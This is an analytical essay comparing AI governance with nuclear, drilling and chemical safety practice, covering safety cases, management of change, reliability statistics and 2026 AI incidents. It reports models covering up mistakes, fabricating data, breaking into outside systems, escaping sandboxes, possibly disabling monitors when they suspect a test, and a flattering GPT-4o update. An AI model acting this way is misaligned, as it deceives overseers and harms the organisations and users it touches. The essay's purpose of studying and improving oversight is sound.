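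A guard also needs a defined boundary for the safe region. Reactor engineers derive that boundary from physics, so the simple shutdown system depends on a process model even though it doesn't contain one. During training, an AI developer can set a crude boundary, such as letting no traffic leave the cluster. That boundary can't be kept for deployed agents, because customers pay for agents that read their email, change their code and spend their money. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard suits work that is hard to do but easy to check, and nobody has a short list of measurements that separates a helpful week of an agent's work from a harmful one. OpenAI accepts that as models gain wider access, it has to depend more on their alignment, which it can't yet verify.

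### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The company would like these documents to become safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

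The safety case has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company contains the model and how the company monitors it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the surrounding procedure. A colleague who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then read the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm in time, training pauses automatically. The leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

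Much of this would work without a theory of neural networks. An automatic pause would provide the stop mechanism that the researchers lacked in 2019, when their model learned overnight to write obscene text. A dissenter whose objections require an answer, backed by reviewers with a veto, has more influence than the devil's advocates whom Kroll and colleagues found ineffective. According to The Indian Express, though, the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal use or public release. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

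Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to write a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement without agreed principles, while their company pushed to continue. He thinks they would probably end up giving dangerous models official approval. He would rather have governments slow AI research directly while people develop a science of risk assessment.

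His objection is strongest against a safety case that claims the model itself is trustworthy. A case that rests on containment is easier to judge, because a reviewer can ask for the network diagram and hire someone to attack the network. OpenAI relies heavily on containment during training because it cannot yet fully count on alignment to prevent harm. Claims about what a model would do with more freedom will be much harder to assess. Outside assessors have started on some of them. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, four organisations signed agreements with OpenAI in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Another, Goodfire, will study the models' internal workings.

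### The pressure test at Macondo

A crew with a good process model can still explain away a bad test result. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig tested the cement in the Macondo well much as in the invented example. They replaced mud with seawater, released the pressure in the drill pipe and shut the pipe. The gauge should have stayed at zero. They tried three times, and the pressure came back each time, reaching 1,400 psi on the last.

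In its 2011 report, the national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the Deepwater Horizon disaster described how the crew responded to the pressure reading. Someone on the rig explained it as a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud higher up pressed on the fluid below and pushed up the gauge. The crew then repeated the test on a different pipe leading to the same part of the well. Nothing flowed from it for half an hour, and they declared the test a success, although the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. The two pipes should have shown the same pressure because they were connected to the same space. The well blew out that night, and 11 men died.

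The Deepwater Horizon crew understood the physics of the negative pressure test. Their problem was closer to the one that safety culture is meant to solve. The job was almost finished, and the people in charge accepted a reassuring explanation. A physical model of the process therefore does not protect an organisation that prefers good news. The commission also found that neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. The crew could have worked out beforehand what reading would count as a failure, but no rule required them to write it down.

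Suppose an AI team sees a model try to disable its monitor during an evaluation, and someone suggests that the model had guessed it was in a test and was playing along. This could be true, or it could be a mistaken explanation like the "bladder effect", which the Macondo crew used to explain abnormal pressure readings. An engineer at Macondo could have shown by hand calculation that the bladder effect did not explain the readings, as investigators later did. The AI team cannot calculate how often the model should behave this way if their explanation is right. A sceptical colleague can ask for more tests, but the model may recognise those too.

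The main thing a physical model of the process adds to a safety culture is a way to settle disagreements. People with the right attitudes will stop and ask about an odd result on a rig or at an AI company. On a rig, the model gives an answer that doesn't depend on who is asking, so a stubborn junior can win the argument, and a manager who overrules her leaves evidence of a mistake. At an AI company, the junior has only her opinion against someone else's, and the people with authority or a deadline will tend to prevail. Vetoes and dissenting reports make it easier to stop, but they don't show who is right.

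### What would count as a process model for AI

Developers know that a model rewarded for cheating during training tends to cheat more, which is why OpenAI tells staff in its guidelines to find and repair the tasks that reward it. This is an account of cause and effect, though without numbers. OpenAI also asks researchers to investigate serious misbehaviour by experiment, for instance by removing one ingredient of training to see whether the misbehaviour stops. Enough of these experiments might produce a process model.

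The test should compare measurements with predictions made beforehand, as Byrnes's colleagues did with their sensors. Before evaluating a new model, a developer could record a forecast that the model will take unauthorised actions in between two and five of every 10,000 tasks of a certain kind, and that a particular change to its training would halve the figure. An outside body would hold the forecast and check it. One correct forecast would mean little, but several in a row would mean more if they were more accurate than simply assuming that each new model will behave like the last.

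The forecasts would also have to hold in real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers could use a model's internal workings to predict how it will act in an untested situation, just as drillers can apply the mud formula to a well that nobody has drilled. Unforeseen kinds of failure, like those OpenAI's staff encountered in the summer, would count against the developer even if all its numerical forecasts were correct.

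## Rapid change of models, and safety methods built for stable plant

A developer that records a forecast of how its model will behave needs months of real use to check the forecast. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew one of its main models from ChatGPT after 174 days. Nuclear and chemical plants also change, but usually slowly enough for people to study each change before making it.

### What the chemical safety rule requires

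The standard American version of management of change is part of OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a 1992 rule for refineries and chemical plants. OSHA is the federal agency for safety at work. Under the rule, a company needs a written procedure for changes to a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and buildings. Before each change, somebody has to settle five points:

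- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- what it does to the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- what authorisation it needs

The rule doesn't specify who must sign, so a company might ask for a shift supervisor's signature on a small change and the plant manager's on a large one.

Companies can skip all this for a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. If a fitter replaces a failed pump with another of the same specification, nobody has to review the change. If the new pump is faster, an engineer has to check whether the extra flow could overfill a tank downstream. The company then corrects its drawings, safe limits and operating procedures, and trains everyone the change affects before the equipment starts up again. For larger changes, a separate review before start-up confirms that these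 steps are complete. A team must also update the whole hazard analysis at least every five years.

US reactors come under a different rule, 50.59. It lets an operator alter the plant without the regulator's prior approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria. For example, the operator needs approval if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that engineers have already analysed, or if it could cause a type of accident they have not analysed.

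Both rules save reviewers' time by letting harmless changes through, but they depend on good records. The fitter can recognise a replacement in kind because the pump has a specification, and the nuclear engineer can identify a new type of accident because the known types are listed.

### What counts as a change to a model

An AI developer makes many changes, but it has no design specification to separate routine ones from the rest. The most obvious change is a new set of weights, the adjustable numbers that training produces. Version numbers don't reliably show how much the weights have changed. GPT-5.5 is numbered as a small step from GPT-5.4, but the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* (2026) describes a new base model.

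Companies also change a model's behaviour without changing its name. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for users on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies the company's announcements. The main GPT-6 model did not change on the more expensive plans, so two customers using GPT-6 could get different behaviour. In a few minutes, a developer can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

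Giving a model new tools can affect safety more than updating its weights. On 29 September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, have their own computers in the cloud and keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that a month later some users' dots could text them unprompted. A model that could previously only give bad advice can do damage by itself once it has a computer and access to somebody's email. Similarly, a new pipe between two units in a chemical plant can create a hazard even if each unit worked safely alone.

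A new safeguard is also a change. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which reduces one hazard but can fail and cause others. Similarly, an AI company that blocks questions about hacking may leave people who defend hospital networks without help.

The hardest changes to review are the ones customers make. A Boeing subsystem had a good record on a military tanker before it went into the 737 MAX, and an AI model can similarly move from drafting emails to approving loans without its developer knowing. OpenAI at least treats how customers access a model as a reason for a separate check. When it launched GPT-5.5 in its own products, it held back access for other companies' software because, as it wrote in *Introducing GPT-5.5*, such uses "require different safeguards".

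If each configuration of a model triggered a full review, nobody could keep up. Suppose a company offers three models, each with four settings for how long it reasons and ten tools that a customer can switch on or off. That makes 3 × 4 × 2¹⁰, or 12,288, combinations. A plant engineer can rule out most combinations of valves and pumps because the drawings show which ones affect each other. Without such drawings, an AI developer would have to test a sample and hope it was representative.

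### How long a model lasts

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to El Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026), and retired it from ChatGPT on 14 October as planned. OpenAI plans to retire its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 23 December. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that the company says it will generally retire models two generations back to free computing power for newer ones.

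The retirement of GPT-5.5 did not affect the application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Models stay available longer in the API. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists an API shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for GPT-5 and none yet for GPT-5.5.

| | Start | End or planned end | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
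| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 | 167 |
| GPT-5 in the API | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
| A US reactor's first licence | | 40 years later | 14,610 |

A reactor's first licence lasts 84 times as long as GPT-5.5 did in ChatGPT, and the regulator can renew it for 20 years at a time. The plant changes somewhat more than this comparison suggests, because operators replace part of the fuel every 18 to 24 months and, over the decades, some very large components. But they rarely change the basic design, so an engineer who studied the plant ten years ago still knows most of what matters about it.

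Chemical plants are a closer comparison, because OSHA's limit of five years between full hazard analyses allows for gradual change. In the 259 days after it released GPT-5, OpenAI released five successors, the last of them GPT-5.5, or one every seven or eight weeks. At that pace, a developer would release about 35 models in five years.

Customers get some protection from rapid model changes. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before it removes a generally available model from the API, and it sells dated versions, so a hospital can stay on the one it has tested. After that, the old name stops working and the hospital's software gets an error. For two of its Gemini 2.5 models, Google will instead send requests to newer models from 1 December 2026, so customers' code keeps working but the answers change, as TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) warns. The error is more annoying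 but safer, since it forces somebody to notice the change. ChatGPT also moves old conversations to a newer model automatically, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

None of these is clearly a replacement in kind. One GPT-5.6 user said in a comment quoted by TechRadar that no newer model comes close to it for cybersecurity research. He may be wrong, but the company has no specification it could use to prove that.

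### Downer on airliners and reactors

John Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2023) offers an explanation of why slow change might matter so much. Downer is puzzled that airliners are about as reliable as their makers claim, because engineers' tests and calculations always simplify the world and so should never be able to show that a complicated machine will almost never fail. Engine makers, for instance, fire dead birds into a running engine to check that it can survive a flock, but somebody has to choose the number, weight and speed of the birds, and a real flock may be different.

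Downer thinks airliners became reliable through use. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so what people learn from one airliner still applies to the next. Thousands of similar aircraft fly for decades, which reveals faults that tests missed. Investigators study each failure, and the industry corrects the fault across the fleet.

One of his examples is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large piece of its roof over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Small cracks had joined up in an old fuselage that had spent years in salty air. Tests on a newer fuselage had not reproduced those conditions. The engineers had reasoned well from what they knew, and it took an accident to show that they were wrong. Airlines then changed how they inspected ageing aircraft.

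Reactors are too few and too varied in design to build up experience comparable to that of jetliners, and people would not tolerate the accidents that such learning would require. Downer (2016) concludes in *The Aviation Paradox* that we can "know" jetliners but not reactors.

If he is right, the nuclear industry, which some people want AI developers to copy, has not solved the problem either. Reactors stay much the same for decades, but there are only a few hundred of them to learn from. A popular AI model may hold more conversations in a week than anyone could read in a lifetime, but its developer then replaces it. How much of that experience applies to the next model depends on how alike the two are. Aircraft engineers can show that a new design uses the same alloy and the same joint as an earlier one. AI developers can compare two models' answers, but they can't yet tell from the weights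 whether an old fault remains or a new one has appeared.

Downer's account is hard to test, since airliners also have strict regulators, well-trained crews and customers who notice crashes. A stable design also doesn't help a company that loses track of its own alterations. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Investigators found that factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and had not put back the bolts that held it. Boeing could find no record of the removal. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* treats such a simple and preventable error as an ominous anomaly. Good management of change would have caught the error without any new knowledge of aircraft.

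### Plans that change during the job

Drilling plans change far more often than reactors do, but OSHA's rule exempts well drilling. A separate federal rule, issued a few months after the Macondo disaster, requires management of change offshore.

The Macondo well needed a formal risk review when its plans changed. According to the national commission's report, BP's engineers revised the plan for closing the well several times in its last days. They emailed the rig the final version, which included the switch from mud to seawater, at 10:43 on the morning of 20 April 2010, about eleven hours before the explosion. The commission found no sign that anyone had formally reviewed the plan's risks.

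An AI developer shortly before a launch is probably more like that rig than like a nuclear plant, with a deadline and a plan that people are still editing. But a driller can work out within hours how a new plan will affect the pressure, because the same mud formula applies to any plan. An AI developer who changes the training, the tools or the prompt on launch day has to run the tests again, and may not have time.

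### When AI makes the changes

AI now does much of the work of changing AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

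These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A share of code is also a poor measure of importance. In 2019, flipping a single sign made OpenAI's model write obscene text, while thousands of lines that draw a chart may be harmless.

Even so, the figures are a problem for anyone who wants a second person to review each change. If Anthropic's engineers themselves wrote as much code in May as before, an 80 per cent share for Claude would mean five times as much code to review. Reviewers could spend a fifth as long on each change, the company could hire more reviewers, or AI could do some of the reviewing.

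A reviewer also needs someone to question. OSHA requires every hazard analysis team to include an employee with experience of the process being analyzed. An engineer who changes a program can usually explain what she was trying to do and what she was unsure about. If Claude made the change, the reviewer can ask Claude, but its explanation may not match how it produced the code.

AI reviewers don't get bored, so they are less likely than people to start signing off changes without reading them after a few months, and they find many ordinary programming mistakes. They are least useful when they are copies of the model that wrote the code, because they share its weaknesses. A company can reduce this problem by using different reviewers. Before OpenAI let dots send text messages through an outside provider, it had its own frontier models and specialists from other firms test the arrangement's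 security. That is sensible for a messaging service, because an outsider can recognise a break-in, but fewer outsiders could recognise that a change to training had made the next model slightly more inclined to deceive.

### Quick changes as quick corrections

People who work on software often see rapid change as a safety measure. A faulty reactor design may stay in service for decades, but OpenAI can fix a fault in ChatGPT for everyone in a day. GPT-6 reached free users in the second week of October, and three weeks later OpenAI updated it to be less flattering. New models can also be safer. According to TechRadar, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol protects teenagers better in conversations about eating disorders and dangerous activities.

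On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main model, and the new version flattered users, praising their bad ideas and encouraging their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), it said that its automated tests and trials with users had looked good, but some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it launched the update despite the testers' concerns.

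The conditions for quick correction here were about as good as they get. Millions of people saw the fault within days, they complained in public, and OpenAI could return to the previous version. The episode also supports the use of management of change. The testers showed a questioning attitude, and a procedure requiring someone to answer their doubts before launch might have stopped the update. OpenAI later promised to treat such doubts about behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch.

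Being able to repair software quickly helps less when a bad update can do damage even faster. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI companies to count the delivery of updates as a source of risk. They mention the security firm CrowdStrike, which on 19 July 2024 sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand, some over several days. Bloomfield and Rushby add that this risk uses up part of the total a company can accept. If a service is allowed to fail badly once in 10,000 days and its updates account for half of that, everything else, including the AI, has to be twice as safe as it would if updates carried no risk.

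Quick correction therefore works when a fault appears soon and does limited harm, and the company still controls every copy of the model. Flattery, wrong answers and many jailbreaks are faults of this kind. Quick correction fails when the model's weights are public, when the model misbehaves only when it has a rare opportunity, or when the harm can't be undone. The possibility of irreversible harm is why Byrnes thinks successful trials under different conditions provide so little reassurance. A developer may not know which kind of fault it has until after the launch.

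### Safety cases that update themselves

In other industries, engineers usually write a safety case before a system goes into service and seldom revise it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues, proposes software that would keep the safety case up to date as the model and its surroundings change. The idea comes from self-driving cars. Developers would write the safety argument in a form that a computer can check for consistency with the current system. They would also attach a measurable indicator to each important claim, with a limit beyond which the claim is no longer safe to rely on.

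Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate this on a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Suppose, to simplify, that the argument depends on the claim that the model can't break into a well-defended network, and the indicator is a success rate below 1 per cent in test attacks. The company then gives the model a new tool, and the rate rises to 4 per cent. The software marks the claim and every conclusion that depends on it as unsupported, and alerts the people who decide whether the model stays in use.

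This would make management of change much faster, because nobody would have to reread a long document after every change. But the software can detect only what the indicators measure. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, so an automatic safety case would have shown no problem. Cârlan and colleagues accept that getting the original argument right still matters most, especially for the most severe risks.

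Changing a model's weights is harder to handle than adding a new tool. In a plant, engineers use the drawings to find which parts of a safety case a new pump affects. New weights could affect every claim about a model's behaviour, so a cautious system would mark all those claims as unsupported, and the company would have to test them all again. Automating the marking may still be worthwhile, but most of the time saved would come from faster tests.

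### What developers already do

Several of OpenAI's practices in 2026 resemble parts of management of change. Besides its safety reviews between stages, it had nearly 200 early-access partners try GPT-5.5 before release. When it released GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for biologists, to large organisations on 30 October, it also kept the model off by default during a two-week preview so that each organisation's administrators could decide who should have access.

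Other changes leave the work to customers. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from its programming tool Codex, it named a replacement and told customers to update their own agents and scheduled tasks, according to OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026). OSHA would expect a plant to assess how such a change would affect safety before making it. A small firm with a dozen automated tasks may only change the model name and see whether anything breaks.

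The review most like a regulator's came before the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the US administration asked OpenAI to delay the model. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. So outsiders can review a frontier model and get changes made before its release. Even with the delay, GPT-5.6 came out 77 days after GPT-5.5.

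## Judging safety without accident statistics

A company that replaces its models about twice a year has little time to build up a safety record for each one. Offshore drilling companies can check their practices against decades of accident statistics, but nuclear power has had so few severe accidents that its engineers have spent fifty years estimating the risk in other ways.

### Blowouts per well

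SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, started a database of offshore blowouts in the early 1980s, and companies that assess the risks of new wells now pay for its upkeep. *SINTEF Offshore Blowout Database* (Holand, 2025) reports 729 incidents worldwide, 324 of them in US federal waters in the Gulf of Mexico. The 729 incidents range from full blowouts to well releases, in which a little oil or gas escapes before the crew closes a second barrier.

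Calculating how often blowouts occur requires a count of wells as well as blowouts. Officer of the Watch's *The Probability of an Offshore Accident* (2013) reports 64 blowouts and well releases in British and Norwegian waters between 1980 and 2008, when companies drilled 12,120 wells. That is one incident for every 189 wells drilled, though some may have happened in wells that were already producing. The article puts the frequency of full blowouts during exploration drilling to North Sea standards at about 1 in 3,200 for normal wells and 1 in 530 for wells with unusually high pressure and temperature.

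An oil company can use such figures to estimate the risk of a well it has not drilled yet. Equinor's *Blowout scenario analysis, Mistral Sør* puts the chance of a blowout from one planned Norwegian exploration well at about 1 in 9,200, and estimates that a blowout at the seabed would last 15 days on average.

These blowout rates are uncertain. The French institute for industrial risk, INERIS, gives 5.2 blowouts per 1,000 offshore exploration wells, nearly 50 times Equinor's figure. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the regions, years and kinds of release each one includes. In BOEM (2014), the US offshore energy regulator judged the data on lost well control good enough to calculate frequencies and confidence intervals, but it had no figures for the number of wells at each water depth, so nobody could use the data to work out how much riskier deep water is.

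Still, drillers have a measured link between small events and large ones, which AI developers lack. In the Gulf of Mexico, Britain and Norway between 1980 and 2022, 27 of 156 blowouts that reached the surface caught fire, but only 3 of 97 well releases did. Holand's database also lists 34 events that caused severe pollution. In *Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators, Phase I and II*, Holand (2017) sorts incidents by the work under way and looks for equipment failures, human errors and the tests that crews had run beforehand. After a well release, a manager can therefore find out how often such events turn into something worse.

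### Few meltdowns, many faulty pumps

The world's nuclear power plants have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have wrecked five reactor cores. A few early reactors also partially melted, so the count depends on which accidents are included.

Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is about one per 6,700, but with so few accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 2,300 to one per 32,000. The average also combines very different reactor designs. Many engineers would leave out Chernobyl for that reason when judging an American reactor, leaving only two accidents to count. The historical record therefore can't show whether a particular plant meets the American limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years.

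In the early 1970s, engineers had even less accident data. The US government commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. In 1975 the study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year by combining the rates of failures that happen often enough to count.

Suppose a reactor's cooling system springs a leak once in 100 years. An emergency pump should then start, but it fails to do so 1 time in 100. If it fails, a backup pump should start, and that one fails 1 time in 50. An event tree follows each possibility to its end:

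| Emergency pump | Backup pump | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Not needed | Core stays cool | 9,900 in a million |
| Fails | Starts | Core stays cool | 98 in a million |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage | 2 in a million |

The last line is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/50, or once in 500,000 years. No plant has run nearly that long, but plants test their pumps regularly, so the industry has records of thousands of starts. When there are few records, engineers use a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. The backup pump might fail because it has no power, because a valve is stuck, or because a technician left it switched off after a test. Engineers add the chances of these causes to estimate how likely the pump is to fail.

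The method can go badly wrong if the analysts miss a common cause. If both pumps in the example share a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the estimated frequency of core damage rises sixfold, to about once in 83,000 years. A tree also contains only the accidents that the analysts thought of. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, Three Mile Island had a small loss of coolant made worse by operators' mistakes, the kind of accident that the study had identified as a large part of the risk.

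### How close a near miss came

The Three Mile Island accident also had a precursor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water, as the operators at Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent of full power, someone noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. No warning about the incident reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

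The NRC began analysing precursors systematically in 1979. An analyst takes a real event, finds its place in the event tree and treats the failures that happened as certain. The analyst then calculates the chance that the rest of the sequence would have followed. In the invented plant, a leak followed by a failed emergency pump leaves only the backup pump, so the chance of core damage was 1 in 50. The NRC calls an event a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million.

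Precursors also provide a check on the original estimate. Suppose an industry runs its reactors for 1,000 reactor-years and has a dozen precursors whose remaining chances of core damage add up to 0.05. That suggests core damage about once in 20,000 reactor-years, even though no core has been damaged. This estimate still depends on the tree, but it uses real events in place of some assumed frequencies.

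To estimate how close a plant came to an accident, analysts need to know about the fault and what it could have led to. After inspectors found the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, NRC analysts could calculate the risk because they knew what would happen if the lid gave way. They put the chance that it would have led to core damage at roughly 6 in 1,000, which made it one of the worst precursors since Three Mile Island.

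### What a clean record can prove

AI developers have no event tree of this kind, so they may be tempted to treat the absence of a terrible accident so far as proof of safety. The strength of that evidence can be calculated.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, so testers need about 3/p trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. A single reactor would have to run for about 30,000 years without core damage to show from its record alone that it meets the American limit.

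Three million trials is not many for a popular chatbot, so AI developers can measure some failure rates better than reactor operators can. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000, its developer could find out within days, provided someone recognises the advice as dangerous. But heavy use also makes a low failure rate matter more. At a rate of one in a million, a company whose models carry out a billion tasks a day would have 1,000 failures a day, which might be tolerable if the failures were rude replies but not if they were attacks on hospitals.

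For a system that runs continuously, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked in 1993 how long a clean past allows anyone to expect a clean future. Assume that the system fails at some constant rate λ. Its chance of surviving for a time t is then e^(−λt). Assume also that before seeing any evidence, one considers every value of λ equally plausible. After a clean period t, high rates have become less believable, in proportion to e^(−λt). Averaging over the rates that remain gives a simple formula for the chance of surviving a further time s:

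chance = t / (t + s)

GPT-5.5 spent 174 days in ChatGPT. A model that went that long without a serious failure would have an even chance of lasting another 174 days without one, a 32 per cent chance of lasting another year and less than a 5 per cent chance of lasting another ten. It would need 990 years without a serious failure to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting ten more.

The formula can understate safety because it assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate. Someone with good independent reasons to expect a low rate, such as a tested process model, can claim much more than t/(t + s). Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software for aircraft and reactors, where testing alone could never establish the reliability that people wanted. The formula can also overstate safety, because it assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same and that somebody notices every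 failure. An AI agent that hides its mistakes would therefore appear safer than it is.

A million copies of a model accumulate about 2,700 years of use in a day. This is good evidence about failures that occur independently in each copy, but poor evidence about a weakness that all the copies share and that appears only in circumstances that haven't come up yet.

When the developer replaces the model, t goes back to zero. The developer can argue that the new model resembles the old one, so part of the old record should count. If half of the 174 days count, the chance of getting through the next 174 is one in three. If none count, the old record is no evidence of the new model's safety. AI developers have no accepted way to decide what fraction of the days should count.

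### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most people outside the AI companies knew of few serious incidents to learn from. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some security experts had said it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act, and in July many of them wondered whether the break-in at Hugging Face was that event.

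More disclosures followed. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI described six cases in which its models had, without permission, covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet. OpenAI's agents had also put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, broken into an Australian government system and interacted with US government websites in ways OpenAI had not expected but did not consider breaches. Anthropic said its models had got into three outside organisations, and Meta also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* also lists Google among the companies that have disclosed incidents since July.

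On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. The report relies on unnamed sources, who said that the total could grow, that it included failed attempts, and that most of the incidents were not known to have done any harm. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. OpenAI had already paused some of its training and expected its review to take months.

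The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a model took actions nobody had authorised in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent.

The 8 per cent rate of unsanctioned actions can't be carried over to ordinary use, because testers don't choose tasks, tools and temptations in the proportions in which customers meet them. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of certain runs, but Anthropic had built those runs so that the model couldn't complete the task without escaping. A request to summarise a spreadsheet hardly ever creates that situation.

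The Institute's figure is still useful for comparing models. If the next model takes unsanctioned actions in 40 of the same 122 runs, something has got worse, whatever the rate in ordinary use.

### Why tens of thousands of events are not yet statistics

The break-in at Hugging Face could count as one incident, as about 700 if each agent that took part is counted, or as more than 17,000 if each automated action Hugging Face recorded is counted. SINTEF settled this question for blowouts long ago by sorting them by where the flow came from and how far it got. AI companies have no common definition of an incident, so their totals can't be compared.

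The number of opportunities is just as vague. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. The rate is about 2 per cent if "tens of thousands" means 20,000 incidents and "hundreds of thousands" means 900,000 runs, but 45 per cent if there were 90,000 incidents in 200,000 runs. Even that range is valid only if all the incidents came from those runs, but some happened in real use.

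An incident count also depends on how hard people look. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. By then, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment, and KQED warned that other developers' silence didn't mean nothing had happened to them. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't, and may look more dangerous as a result. Broader tallies also depend on how much people use AI. Stanford's AI Index shows that reported AI incidents rose over the past year, as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* notes, but AI use also grew a lot.

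Nuclear regulators rate events on an international scale from 1 to 7, with each step meant to be about ten times as severe as the last. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7. Sam Altman has called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident OpenAI has seen, but there is no agreed scale for rating it. It isn't obvious how to rank the 53 leaked images against a failed attempt to get into a government website. A privacy regulator would worry more about the images, which affected real people, while someone who fears that AI will escape human control would worry more about the attempt, even though it did no damage.

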